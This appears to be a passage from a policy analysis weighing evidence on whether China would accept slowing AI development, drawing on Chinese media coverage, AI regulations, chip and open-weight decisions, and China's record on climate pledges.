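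Chinese media treated warnings without such demands differently. On 10 September the *Global Times* reported the fears of three Anthropic researchers that uncontrolled AI could destroy humanity within the decade, in an article translated in Cowhig's *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (2026). The same day Guancha's *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* (2026) gave a long and sympathetic account of an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, who had admitted that no laboratory had solved how to monitor and align advanced AI. Even the hostile editorial accepted the danger, arguing that excluding China from AI innovation would raise the risk of losing control.

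So the *Global Times* does not seem to have objected to talk of catastrophe. It may not have objected to slowing down either, because two days later experts quoted by Qi also accused the Americans who opposed any moratorium of trying to contain China. But the newspaper did not say that it would welcome a slowdown without the chip controls, and its editors had every opportunity to.

### "Better slow than sorry"

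In February, the Chinese state newspaper China Daily published *Superintelligence development* (2026) under the headline "Better slow than sorry". The article concludes that it is better to slow down a bit and lay a solid foundation for safety than to seek quick success. The contrast with the September editorials makes it look as if Beijing supported caution until Americans proposed it.

The contrast is weaker than it looks. The February article excerpts an interview with Zeng Yi, and the editors added that the views were not necessarily those of China Daily. Zeng is the scientist whose signature on an open letter MIRI counts as a Chinese signal in its memo. He was discussing superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every respect, and was not responding to an American plan.

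The interview first appeared in the Central Committee's own newspaper, People's Daily (2026), and one of the paper's commentators asked the questions. This makes it a little more significant, because a government racing to develop AI has some reason not to tell its own officials and engineers that slower is better. However, the Chinese text puts the main duty to prevent reckless development on "developed countries" with advanced technology, and China calls itself a developing country. The English version says only "countries with advanced AI technologies", which would include China, so foreign readers saw a more even-handed appeal than Chinese readers did.

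### What the pattern is worth as evidence

China could have published the articles of February and September whether it was racing or was restrained but distrusted Washington. If it was racing, it would praise caution in general, because that commits it to nothing, and attack any plan that might slow it down. If it was restrained, it would praise caution sincerely and attack Amodei's plan because the plan was designed to leave China further behind.

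This kind of distrust exists alongside interest in cooperation. Xiao Qian, who argues that the two countries can work together on AI safety despite their mutual distrust, was among the experts who criticised Amodei in the *Global Times*, pointing out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, wrote in a widely read post that he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race" and that he did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. His example shows that someone can dislike the race and still reject an American plan to slow it. But he was thinking mainly about AI replacing his own work, and *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) presents him as one engineer speaking for himself.

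The reaction is good evidence that Beijing distrusts American proposals but weak evidence about whether it would ever slow down. An example with invented numbers illustrates this. An observer again starts with a 30% belief that China is restrained, made up of 10% for a restrained China that trusts American motives and 20% for one that does not. In this example, 90% of racing states, 90% of distrustful restrained states and 20% of trusting restrained states would attack a plan like Amodei's. Out of 100 states, 63 racing, 18 distrustful restrained and 2 trusting restrained ones would attack it. After seeing the attack, the observer's belief that China is restrained falls only to about 24%, while the belief that it is both restrained and trusting falls from 10% to about 2%.

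Beijing also gave up no deal by rejecting the plan. Amodei runs a company and could not offer China anything on Washington's behalf, and Trump dismissed the idea within two days, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

The two governments kept talking despite the hostility. The AI dialogue they agreed on in late September was due to hold its next session in November, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November, three days after the *Qiushi* essay came out, and said afterwards that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. China's short record of the meeting adds little detail. A state racing to develop AI would also willingly attend such talks. It would have more difficulty responding to an American offer to slow down that left out the chip controls, because it could no longer cite containment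 as a reason to refuse.

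## What China's AI rules and spending show about restraint

To comply with regulation, Chinese AI companies already hire compliance staff, test their models against thousands of questions and wait for officials to approve a launch. These burdens are evidence of restraint only if they slow the development of stronger models or keep a dangerous one away from users, and only if a government racing to lead in AI would not have imposed them anyway.

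### Filing a model before launch

The main duty is to pass a test and get official approval before launching any service that could sway public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice means almost every chatbot. This duty comes from the Interim Measures on generative AI, which the CAC and six other agencies issued in July 2023. A company that builds an app on another firm's approved model only has to register the app with the local CAC office.

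Since 2025 the assessment has had its own national standard, GB/T 45654-2025. Its 31 risk categories cover content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and service reliability, according to Zhang and colleagues. Under the 2024 TC260 document on which the standard is based, a company writes at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

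Zhang and colleagues see the standard's numerical thresholds as a sign that regulators are willing to impose "capability-based" safety standards. That reading seems too generous, because the thresholds measure how reliably a model behaves, and a very powerful model can pass as easily as a weak one.

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) counts 1,245 approved services and 955 registered apps at the end of October 2026. It gives no waiting times, but consultants who prepare the paperwork commonly quote three to six months. Approvals rose from about 20 a month in 2024, by Concordia AI's count, to about 67 a month in September and October 2026. The process is clearly not closing the market, though the totals don't prove that approval is easy, because they leave out companies that failed or gave up.

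The wait also delays only a model's public launch. The Interim Measures exempt models that a company develops without offering them to the public in mainland China, so a laboratory can use a new model internally, and train the next one, while officials are still testing it. A company that waited six months would lose users and revenue at home, but its research would slow very little.

### Labels and ethics review

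Labelling is even less burdensome, because developers add the labels, platforms check for them, and nobody has to wait for permission. In a 2026 campaign against abuses of AI apps, Beijing's local authorities dealt with 2,337 accounts and 57 apps and removed 92,800 pieces of content, *Science and Technology Daily* reported.

Ethics review matters more for restraint because it covers research. The industry ministry and nine other agencies issued the current measures in April 2026, and Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) translates them. A company or university must set up an ethics committee and apply to it for approval of any AI project that may endanger, for example, human dignity, public order or health. Under the general procedure, at least five members review the application and have 30 days to decide. For projects on a special list, experts chosen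 by the government then check the decision, which can take another 30 days. The committee can refuse a project or suspend it later.

In theory, a strict committee could use these powers to stop a dangerous training run, because it must consider whether people can control the system and intervene in it. But the committee usually belongs to the company whose project it reviews. The special list covers systems that join humans and machines, models that can influence public opinion, and highly autonomous decision-making where safety or health is at risk. It does not include models that could improve themselves or help build weapons. Services that already need CAC approval may also skip the expert check if that approval covers ethics, which probably exempts most of the best-known models.

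### The agent guidelines of May 2026

The CAC, the planning agency and the industry ministry issued guidelines on AI agents on 8 May 2026. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026) translates them. The agencies want developers to distinguish between decisions only the user may make, those that need the user's permission, and those an agent may make alone. In sensitive sectors, regulators will decide where companies may use agents, and can require filing, testing and product recalls. For office work and entertainment, the agencies rely mostly on companies to assess themselves.

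Geopolitechs expects this to make an agent for hospitals, banks or courts much more expensive to bring to market than an office assistant. That could restrain deployment if regulators kept profitable products out of hospitals until their makers had shown they were safe. The guidelines' passage on sensitive sectors sets no waiting period or passing standard, so the cost depends on how strictly each regulator applies it.

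The industry ministry followed with a notice on 6 November about phones and other devices sold with agents already installed. According to Xinhua, the notice calls for risk assessments and better testing before devices may connect to telecom networks, and for experts to review major online upgrades before users receive them. A ministry official said the notice would also stimulate consumer spending on these devices.

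Officials have been open that the guidelines are also meant to promote the adoption of AI agents. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official described them as a way to carry out the AI Plus programme, which sets targets for agent adoption. The guidelines also call for continued improvement in general-purpose models. Geopolitechs sums up the approach as "deploy first, govern along the way".

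Regulators have also made some rules easier for companies to follow. The final rules on companion chatbots ban virtual partners for minors, but Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that the drafters removed requirements that would have been hard for the industry to meet at scale.

| Rule | Who pays | Delay or expense | What it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
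| Filing and the GB/T 45654 tests | Developers of public services | Commonly three to six months, plus testing staff | Content and public launch |
| Labelling | Developers and platforms | Engineering work, no wait | Content |
| Ethics review | Companies, universities and laboratories | Normally up to 30 days, or 60 for listed projects | Research, if the committee objects |
| Agent guidelines | Makers of agents, mainly in sensitive sectors | Not yet specified | Use |

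None of these rules sets a ceiling on capability, and a racing government would have its own reasons for most of them.

### Company promises and published tests

In December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments under a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards, including by having people attack them to find weaknesses. Concordia AI noted that the commitments had no timetable.

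The new text of July 2025 asks signatories to do more to assess how people could abuse AI "in frontier fields". Zhang and colleagues count five signatories that had not signed the first version, while DeepSeek was missing from the second, according to AI Frontiers. Signing restrains a company only weakly if it can drop out without explanation.

The China AI Safety and Development Association oversaw the 2025 version. Chinese institutions launched the association that February as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* described it as a loose network of leading research institutions, with no secretariat or executive body. The association gave foreign institutes someone to talk to, but a network this loose cannot inspect laboratories.

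Few Chinese developers publish results from tests for dangerous capabilities. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has released its results on frontier risks, and in 2026 Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) published its GLM-5.3 model's scores on two tests of hacking ability. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack skills but did not disclose the results. Outsiders have therefore had to do some of this assessment themselves. In May 2026, Concordia AI's monitoring project reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

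State-backed testing is expanding but is still voluntary. In February 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) added frontier risks to its safety benchmark, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. CAICT has invited companies to sign up for this year's tests, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Experts from Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, MiniMax and Tencent contributed to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment but does not represent the position of any company or government.

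Companies have little reason to go further while the state doesn't require it. Graylin and colleagues found that leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance matter rather than a research priority of their own. Several people they met blamed American chip controls for leaving less computing power for safety tests. That may be partly true, but laboratories still choose how to divide the chips they have. Official priorities are similar. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of AGI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term.

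### AI Plus and the money behind it

In August 2025, the State Council set out the AI Plus programme, which aims for almost every industry to adopt AI and plans to supply more data, computing power and trained people up to 2035. Officials can measure their success by adoption rates, a much clearer target than any in the safety texts.

Investors and companies are spending heavily as well. AI companies in Beijing raised more than 95 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, over 30% of the national total, *Science and Technology Daily* reported. That puts the total for China at roughly 300 billion yuan. On top of this funding, companies have their own budgets. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that ByteDance, which owns TikTok, planned capital spending of 160 billion yuan for 2026, about half of it on AI chips. There is no official total for AI safety spending to compare with these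 figures.

Much of the public support is local. The same newspaper article describes a ten-point plan by Beijing's city government to promote agents. Qualifying projects can get up to 30 million yuan each, and one district subsidises computing. The plan also promises to explore graded supervision of agents. But Lin Jianhua, a deputy head of the city's planning commission, said the city wanted to support "autonomous evolution" and other new ways of training models, to keep raising the upper limit of intelligence. A month earlier, Framework 3.0 had warned that AI's self-improvement might outrun human control.

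Lin is a city official, and the phrase could mean only that a model learns from its users. Still, officials whose job is to attract investment talk this way. If the warnings about self-improvement had become an instruction to officials, a planning official in the capital would very likely not have promoted self-improvement in public.

### Open weights

Releasing a model's weights is the one step a government can't reverse, because nobody can recall the downloaded copies. A state that expected to need a slowdown would have good reason to protect its ability to withdraw dangerous models.

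China has mostly encouraged open releases. AI Plus supports an open-source ecosystem, and part of the appeal, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*, is that open models help build a market for Chinese chips and carry Chinese technical standards to developing countries. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster 2026) cautions against treating Xi's praise of openness in July as a final decision, because he called for security and control in the same speech.

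Beijing began to tighten its policy in 2026. According to CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, the Commerce Ministry talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about foreign access to their best models, including options as drastic as barring public release. A ban would have made it harder for Chinese companies to attract foreign developers, which they do largely by giving their models away.

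The government chose a much milder policy. In October it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies and asked companies to register certain exports while it settles the final list, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), citing an account affiliated with state television, reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax completed their registration for open releases within days of the proposal. The account also said the controls would not cover foreigners who use Chinese models online.

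That exemption makes some sense as a safety measure, because a company can monitor its online customers and cut them off. It makes at least as much sense if the government wants foreign revenue without giving away its technology. Registration takes a few days, so it does not delay a model for long, whatever the motive.

### The platform crackdown

The Chinese government's treatment of internet platforms in 2020 and 2021 shows that it can impose large losses on successful technology companies.

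In November 2020 regulators stopped Ant Group, Alibaba's payments affiliate, from raising at least $34 billion in a share sale, two days before trading was due to begin. The following April the market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, or about $2.8 billion, for abusing its market power. In July 2021 the CAC ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing company Didi days after it sold shares in New York, and the government barred companies from tutoring children in school subjects for profit. Chinese technology companies lost more than $1 trillion in market value.

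The leadership acted because it worried about monopolies, financial risk, the transfer of data abroad and the cost of raising children, and because it disliked the independence of some very rich founders. It relented in 2022, when the economy was weakening and the Politburo promised to support the platforms' healthy development. So Beijing will accept very large losses for goals it cares about, at least for a year or two.

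But the platform companies faced little close competition from foreign rivals for Chinese customers. Passengers who left Didi mostly went to other Chinese companies. If Chinese laboratories stopped training their strongest models, American companies would increase their lead, which Beijing sees as a military danger. The crackdown therefore shows that the state can restrain its AI companies, but it is much weaker evidence that it would do so during a contest with the United States.

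### Turning down Nvidia chips

The record on chips is more relevant to AI because Beijing accepted a disadvantage in the race itself. Chinese laboratories lack computing power more than anything else. Almost every AI researcher whom Lawfare writers met in China complained that their company could not get enough of it.

In July 2025 the US government said it would let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chip, which the company had weakened to comply with export controls, to China. The CAC summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws, and officials urged Chinese companies to avoid the chip. In September the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told the largest technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia model made for China.

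The harm was probably more than financial. That August, the same newspaper reported that DeepSeek had delayed a new model after officials encouraged it to train on chips from Huawei, the main Chinese supplier. The training runs kept failing, and DeepSeek went back to training on Nvidia chips. If the report is right, official pressure slowed one of China's best laboratories.

Beijing restricted purchases of Nvidia chips to win customers for Huawei and to depend less on a supplier that Washington could cut off, not to prevent AI accidents. It accepted slower progress now in order to have its own chips later, and if that works, China will be able to race harder. Beijing also limited the slowdown. In January 2026 Reuters reported that it had approved some purchases of the H200, a much stronger Nvidia chip.

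The case still weakens one argument against a slowdown, that Chinese leaders would never tolerate any delay in AI. They did tolerate one when they thought the purpose was important enough.

### The best candidate for a safety cost

Beijing is not known to have accepted a comparable loss for the sake of AI safety. The nearest examples come from companies and concern hacking.

In August 2026 Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). During that time, security partners vetted by Z.ai evaluated the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, contrasts this temporary measure with OpenAI and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using their strongest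 hacking models. The weights are now public, so Z.ai delayed the release without withholding any of the model's capabilities.

Moonshot is the best candidate for restraint because it gave up more. On 24 October it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had removed cyber-related data from the model's training material and exercises. The company did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). Leaving a skill out of an open model is a more serious step than adding refusals, because users can remove refusals fairly easily but would have to train the missing skill themselves.

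Beijing may deserve some of the credit. The week before, it had proposed export controls that would ban the export of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that discover vulnerabilities. But Moonshot could not have retrained a large model in a week, so it must have made the decision earlier. It may have been anticipating the rules, worried about its reputation, or sincerely concerned about attacks.

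Moonshot also gave up little. It kept the model's general coding skills and described it as the company's most capable open-weight model in the 3-trillion-parameter class. Moonshot promised not to extend the frontier, but it is still free to catch up with what others have already released.

The draft controls are weaker evidence of restraint than Moonshot's decision. If China were racing for an advantage in AI, it would want to keep hacking tools away from foreigners while its own security services used them, and controls on exports alone would allow that. Moonshot's filter weakened the model for Chinese users too, which a racing government would not have wanted. A rule requiring every Chinese laboratory to apply a similar filter, even to models it never exports, would be the first substantial burden Beijing had imposed for AI safety.

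## China's record on climate pledges

China has made public promises about its greenhouse gas emissions since 2009, usually with a number and a deadline. These pledges are declaratory, since nobody outside China can enforce them. Enough deadlines have passed to compare them with what Beijing did. The incentives resemble those in AI. A country that burns less coal pays the full cost but shares the benefit with the world, so each government would prefer the others to go first.

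### The pledges and their results

China's State Council Information Office wrote in its white paper *Carbon Peaking and Carbon Neutrality* (2025) that "China always honors its commitments". Several outside groups have tested that claim. *China’s new carbon metric leaves Germany-sized gap in its emissions* (Lauri Myllyvirta, 2026) recalculates emissions from official data on fuel use. *Four years on* (Nesan, Qiu and Wang, 2025) gives the fullest count of coal plants abroad. Climate Action Tracker's *China*, updated in November 2026, projects where current policies will lead. *China’s 2025 NDC*, by the climate think tank E3G, assesses the promises on coal. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026) gives the official figures for 2025.

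Carbon intensity is the amount of carbon dioxide (CO2) emitted per unit of economic output. A gigawatt (GW) is roughly the capacity of one large power station.

| Pledge and year made | Deadline | Target | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon intensity (2009) | 2020 | 40–45% below 2005 | Beaten: 48.4% | Official figure, in China Daily |
| Wind and solar capacity (2020) | 2030 | Over 1,200 GW | Beaten in 2024; 2,013 GW by September 2026 | Climate Action Tracker |
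| Non-fossil share of energy (2020) | 2030 | About 25% | On course: 19.8% in 2024 | State Council Information Office |
| Carbon intensity (2021) | 2025 | 18% below 2020 | Missed: 17.7% officially, 12.4% by the earlier definition | Myllyvirta |
| Coal use in China (2021) | 2025, then 2030 | Strictly limit growth, then phase down | Mostly broken at first; use rose only 0.1% in 2025 | E3G; National Bureau of Statistics of China |
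| Coal plants abroad (2021) | None given | Build no new ones | Partly kept: 59.3 GW cancelled, 30.9 GW started up | Nesan and colleagues |
| All greenhouse gases (2025) | 2035 | 7–10% below peak | Open: current policies lead to cuts of about 5% to 23% | Climate Action Tracker |

China has done best on pledges to build something. It passed its wind and solar target six years early. The non-fossil share of energy has been rising by almost one percentage point a year, just fast enough to reach 25% by 2030. Forecasters at the state oil company Sinopec expected 27%, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2025), while Climate Action Tracker projects 25% in its more optimistic scenario.

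China did worse on promises to limit something. It missed its 2025 carbon-intensity target and did little to restrain coal at home. This matters for AI because a promise to slow down would also be a promise to limit something.

### How emissions can rise while China meets its target

A country's emissions equal its carbon intensity multiplied by its output. Suppose a hypothetical economy has an output of 100 and emissions of 100. If it grows by 5% a year for five years, its output reaches 127.6. If its carbon intensity falls by 17% over those years, its emissions are 127.6 × 0.83, or about 106. The country has met a 17% intensity target but emits about 6% more than before. To keep emissions at 100, it would have had to cut intensity by about 22%.

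China's target for 2026 to 2030 is a 17% cut in carbon intensity. In ESG News' *China Targets 17% Carbon Intensity Cut By 2030 In New Climate Plan*, Myllyvirta calls the target "alarmingly lax" because emissions could rise by 3–6% if the economy grows as the government expects.

The target China announced before the 2009 Copenhagen climate summit worked the same way. China beat it comfortably, but its emissions still rose by well over half between 2005 and 2020 because its economy more than tripled.

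Even the fall in intensity may not have been a concession, because it might have happened without the pledge. The economist ZhongXiang Zhang compared the forecasts available at the time. The International Energy Agency already expected carbon intensity to fall by about 40% by 2020, and the US Energy Information Administration expected 45%. By those forecasts, China had promised roughly what it was going to do anyway. A team led by Warwick McKibbin expected a fall of only 26%, so in their model the pledge would have reduced emissions in 2020 by 22%. Such forecasts differ partly because only some include policies a government is still considering. Zhang disagreed with both the Chinese government and some Western scholars about how ambitious the target was.

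### How a clear miss became a narrow one

China's target of cutting carbon intensity by 18% from 2021 to 2025 was binding on officials, and for most of the period the official figures showed them falling behind. *China missed key climate target last year* (Sinar Daily, 2025) reports that carbon intensity fell by 3.4% in 2024, against a goal of 3.9%. Myllyvirta combined the annual figures and found a fall of 12.4% over the five years. In September 2025 the environment minister admitted that the targets had become "more challenging" to meet.

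Six months later, the government's new five-year plan reported a fall of 17.7%. The government had changed what it counted without announcing it. According to a footnote in the statistics bureau's communiqué, carbon intensity now covers "energy activities and industrial production", which adds the CO2 released by cement-making. The new measure also seems to leave out coal and oil that factories turn into chemicals. Both changes made the reported fall larger, because cement production had fallen by 30% in five years while the chemical industry had boomed. Researchers at the Institute for Global Decarbonization Progress estimated in Dialogue Earth that the fall would have been 13–15% under the old definition.

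The new definition is defensible, because cement production does emit CO2 and some of the carbon in plastics stays out of the air. But the new figure implies that China's emissions rose by 7% over the five years, while the old figures implied about 14%. Myllyvirta could not explain a gap of about 380 million tonnes of CO2 a year, even after allowing for everything the new definition appears to cover. Ryna Cui of the University of Maryland told Carbon Brief, which published the analysis, that China's climate goals were improving in coverage, but that unclear and inconsistent definitions left "room for manipulation".

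The revision also makes a larger pledge easier to keep. China has promised to cut carbon intensity by more than 65% between 2005 and 2030. By 2020 intensity had fallen by 48.4%, to 0.516 of its 2005 level. The table adds the next two five-year periods, assuming that China exactly meets its 17% target for the second.

| Figure used for 2021–25 | Calculation | Total cut by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 12.4% (old definition) | 0.516 × 0.876 × 0.83 = 0.375 | 62.5% |
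| 17.7% (new definition) | 0.516 × 0.823 × 0.83 = 0.352 | 64.8% |

The second row is approximate because it combines a 2020 figure from the old definition with later figures from the new one. Still, the new definition brings China within a fraction of a point of its goal. Under the old definition, China would have needed a cut of about 23% in 2026 to 2030, according to an estimate cited by LSE from the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA), the Helsinki organisation where Myllyvirta works.

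Outsiders noticed the change within months because China publishes how much coal, oil and gas it burns. But they could not reverse it, since UN rules let each country define its own climate target. China's next report to the UN, due by the end of 2026, should explain the method.

### Coal at home

In 2021 China promised to "strictly control" new coal power, limit the growth of coal use until 2025 and phase coal down between 2026 and 2030. That autumn, power shortages shut factories across the country. Carbon Brief's *China Briefing, 28 October 2021* (2021) reported that Xi visited an oil field in October and said China must hold its "energy food bowl" in its own hands. E3G concludes that China then backslid on most of its coal pledges because it put energy security and recovery from the pandemic first.

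Developers submitted new or revived proposals for a record 161 GW of coal plants in 2025, according to *‘Rush’ for new coal in China hits record high in 2025* (Patel, 2026). Climate Action Tracker puts total planned capacity at 291 GW, while Japan Beyond Coal's *Boom and Bust* (2026) puts it at more than 500 GW, probably because it includes projects at an earlier stage. The government has also weakened the wording of its pledge. In 2021 it promised that coal use would decline by 2030, but its new five-year plan aims for a peak by then, according to ESG Today's *China Unveils Cautious 2030 Climate Goals*. CREA's *China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* found no binding cap on coal use by power stations.

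Coal use has nevertheless stopped growing. Myllyvirta (2026), in *China's quarterly CO2 falls 3% in largest drop since Covid*, estimated that it fell by 3% in the third quarter of 2026 from a year earlier, and that China's CO2 emissions have been flat or falling since March 2024. Solar, wind and nuclear power grew faster than electricity demand, and the slump in construction reduced demand for steel and cement. The government was still protecting coal. It expected coal power stations to sign annual contracts for 60–70% of the previous year's electricity, according to CREA's *Built for backup, contracted to run*. China may therefore keep its promise to phase down coal without ever limiting coal use.

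### The promise to build no coal plants abroad

On 21 September 2021 Xi told the UN General Assembly that China "will not build new coal-fired power projects abroad". The promise mattered because most other public lenders had already stopped financing such projects. *China’s overseas energy investments after the ‘No Coal’ pledge* (Li, Li and Bo, 2022) describes China as the last resort for public coal finance in many cases.

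Xi did not say whether "build" covered loans and equipment, whether "new" excluded plants that companies had already agreed to build, or whether the promise applied to private companies. He also did not mention captive plants, which supply a factory or mine directly and are not connected to the public grid. Later official guidance, quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, called for "a full stop" to new projects but allowed "cautious progress" on those under construction. Four years after the speech, no government agency had overall responsibility for carrying out the pledge.

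Nesan and colleagues sorted Chinese-backed plants by their status in July 2025:

| Status | Capacity | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled since the pledge | 59.3 GW | Musina-Makhado, South Africa |
| Started up since the pledge | 30.9 GW | Kusile units 5 and 6, South Africa |
| Under construction | 12.1 GW | Prestige, Zimbabwe (captive) |
| Permitted, not yet under construction | 4.7 GW | Phonesack Xekong phases II and III, Laos |
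| Seeking permits or finance | 14.6 GW | Hongshi Silikon, Indonesia (captive) |
| Built but idle | 1.3 GW | Banshkhali, Bangladesh |

These figures add up to almost 123 GW. According to CREA's *2 years later*, Chinese companies and banks were involved in only about 104 GW of planned or unfinished plants when Xi made the pledge. The difference suggests that projects have been added since then. Delong Nickel's fourth phase in Indonesia, for example, was not on the 2024 list, but a year later one unit was running and another 330 MW were under construction, so it is hard to see how the plant is not "new".

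Nearly half of the lifetime CO2 emissions from plants started up since the pledge will come from captive plants. Many of these power nickel smelters in Indonesia, where Chinese companies control more than 75% of nickel refining capacity and supply the makers of electric-car batteries. The largest exception to the pledge is therefore in an industry that China particularly wants to dominate.

*No New Coal*, by Morro, Ratan and colleagues, is more favourable to Beijing than CREA's count. It found no new Chinese investment in overseas coal plants in 2022 and 2023, although 8 GW from earlier deals started up. Its Boston University database covers plants that Chinese companies partly own or that China's two main development banks financed. CREA's figures are higher partly because it also counts plants that Chinese contractors build for other owners. CREA's data also extend two years later.

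The trackers also disagree about whether state finance has stopped. Nesan and colleagues write that state-owned companies and banks pulled out almost immediately, leaving private companies to build the new plants. But *Rise in Chinese off-grid coal plants in Indonesia* (Hutton, 2025) reports on a captive plant co-financed by Sinosure, China's state export insurer. A database of loans from two other institutions could easily miss that kind of support.

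It is not clear how much China gave up. Chinese investors and banks backed about 16 GW of overseas power plants of all kinds a year from 2013 to 2019, but only 4 GW a year from 2020 to 2023, so the business was already shrinking when Xi made the promise. Some projects also failed for unrelated reasons. In Kenya, for example, a court upheld the cancellation of the Lamu plant's environmental licence. In other cases the Chinese withdrawal probably mattered. After the Orion plant in Bangladesh lost its Chinese finance, the government looked for other lenders, and the project was eventually cancelled.

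This is still the best example of restraint in China's climate record. Chinese builders and equipment makers lost orders that some of them wanted, and China received no specific concession in return. But the sacrifice was modest, and Beijing has tolerated a large loophole where a strict reading would have hurt Chinese industry more.

### Why China kept some pledges and missed others

The easiest pledges to keep were those that required less than China was already likely to do. When China announced its target of 1,200 GW of wind and solar, analysts expected the country to exceed it. The 2035 target of 3,600 GW looks similar, since China would need to add about 170 GW a year from now on and added 430 GW in 2025. David Fishman, an energy consultant, warned in 2025 that new electricity pricing rules would make the target harder to meet than it looked. Installation has since slowed to about 170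 GW in the first nine months of 2026, which is still faster than the target requires.

Chinese industry also benefits from the pledges that China has kept. Chinese factories make about 85% of the world's solar panels and 80% of its lithium-ion batteries, and Climate Action Tracker credits clean energy with more than a third of China's economic growth in 2025. When a Chinese province installs solar panels to meet a target, it buys them from Chinese manufacturers. Nobody in China profits from a cap on coal use in the same way, and a cap hurts coal companies and the provinces that depend on them.

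Putting a target into officials' performance evaluations has had mixed results. Every five-year plan from 2006 to 2025 set a target for energy use per unit of output (Center for Global Sustainability, 2026), and the plans added carbon targets in 2011. The first of these plans required a 20% cut in energy use per unit of output by 2010. As the deadline approached, local governments across the country restricted factory production and electricity use, which shows that officials will sacrifice output to reach a target they have to meet. Zhang (2020), in *Regional Pilots and Carbon Pricing in China*, calls such methods effective but inefficient, and says China still had limited success in meeting the goal.

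The 18% target for 2021 to 2025 was binding too, and provinces had their own targets. But China missed it because the same officials also had to maintain the electricity supply and restore growth after the pandemic. Evaluations make officials work towards a target, but they cannot make it the leadership's first priority. They also give a government a reason to change how it measures a target it is about to miss.

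Energy security probably explains more than evaluations do. In the 2025 white paper, the government describes the move to clean energy as conditional on energy security, and after the shortages of 2021 it chose coal. In 2026, when the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz disrupted oil supplies, energy security concerns helped the climate. Drivers used less oil, and electric vehicles reached 67% of car sales in September. In both cases China turned to energy it could produce at home. Seven pledges are too few to separate these causes with confidence, but China seems to keep its climate promises when they also make it richer or less dependent on other countries.

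### Promising little and delivering more

China's defenders see its caution as a virtue. Wang Zhongying, who heads a government-affiliated energy institute, told Carbon Brief that China's targets are a "bottom line" that policymakers are certain they can meet. ChinaFile's *Are China’s Limits on Greenhouse Gas Emissions Meaningful?* described the same habit in 2015, when China seemed well on the way to its Copenhagen target. If Beijing only promises what it already knows how to do, its signature on a limit for AI training would suggest that officials had studied the limit and decided they could accept it.

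China has also kept making climate pledges, even though the United States' withdrawal from the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, gave it an excuse to stop. In November 2025, China submitted its targets for 2035, the first to require its total emissions to fall. Li Shuo of the Asia Society called this a "big psychological jump" for a country whose earlier targets had only slowed the growth of emissions.

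Critics reply that a government shows no restraint by promising what it would have done anyway. A government that cared nothing about the climate but wanted to sell solar panels and burn less imported oil would also have promised 1,200 GW of wind and solar and kept its word. Such a pledge fails the separating condition because an insincere government would lose nothing by making it.

The 2035 target is open to the same criticism. Experts had told Carbon Brief that China needed to cut emissions by at least 30% to do its minimum share to limit warming to 1.5°C. Teng Fei of Tsinghua University called a cut that large "extreme". China chose 7–10%, near the bottom of the range that Climate Action Tracker expects from current policies, though in the tracker's cautious scenario China would still need to do more. China also did not say which year's emissions it would measure the cut from, so it would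 gain some leeway by emitting more before the peak. A 10% cut from a peak of 100 would bring emissions to 90, but the same cut from a peak of 105 would bring them only to 94.5.

A government's overall record can also mislead if most of its pledges were easy to keep. For example, a government that kept 95% of its easy pledges and 30% of its hard ones would keep 82% overall if eight in ten were easy. An observer who applied that figure to a hard pledge would greatly overestimate the chance of its being kept. These numbers are invented, but China's record follows a similar pattern. It comfortably met the targets that forecasters already expected it to meet, but struggled with those that required it to burn less coal than it wanted.

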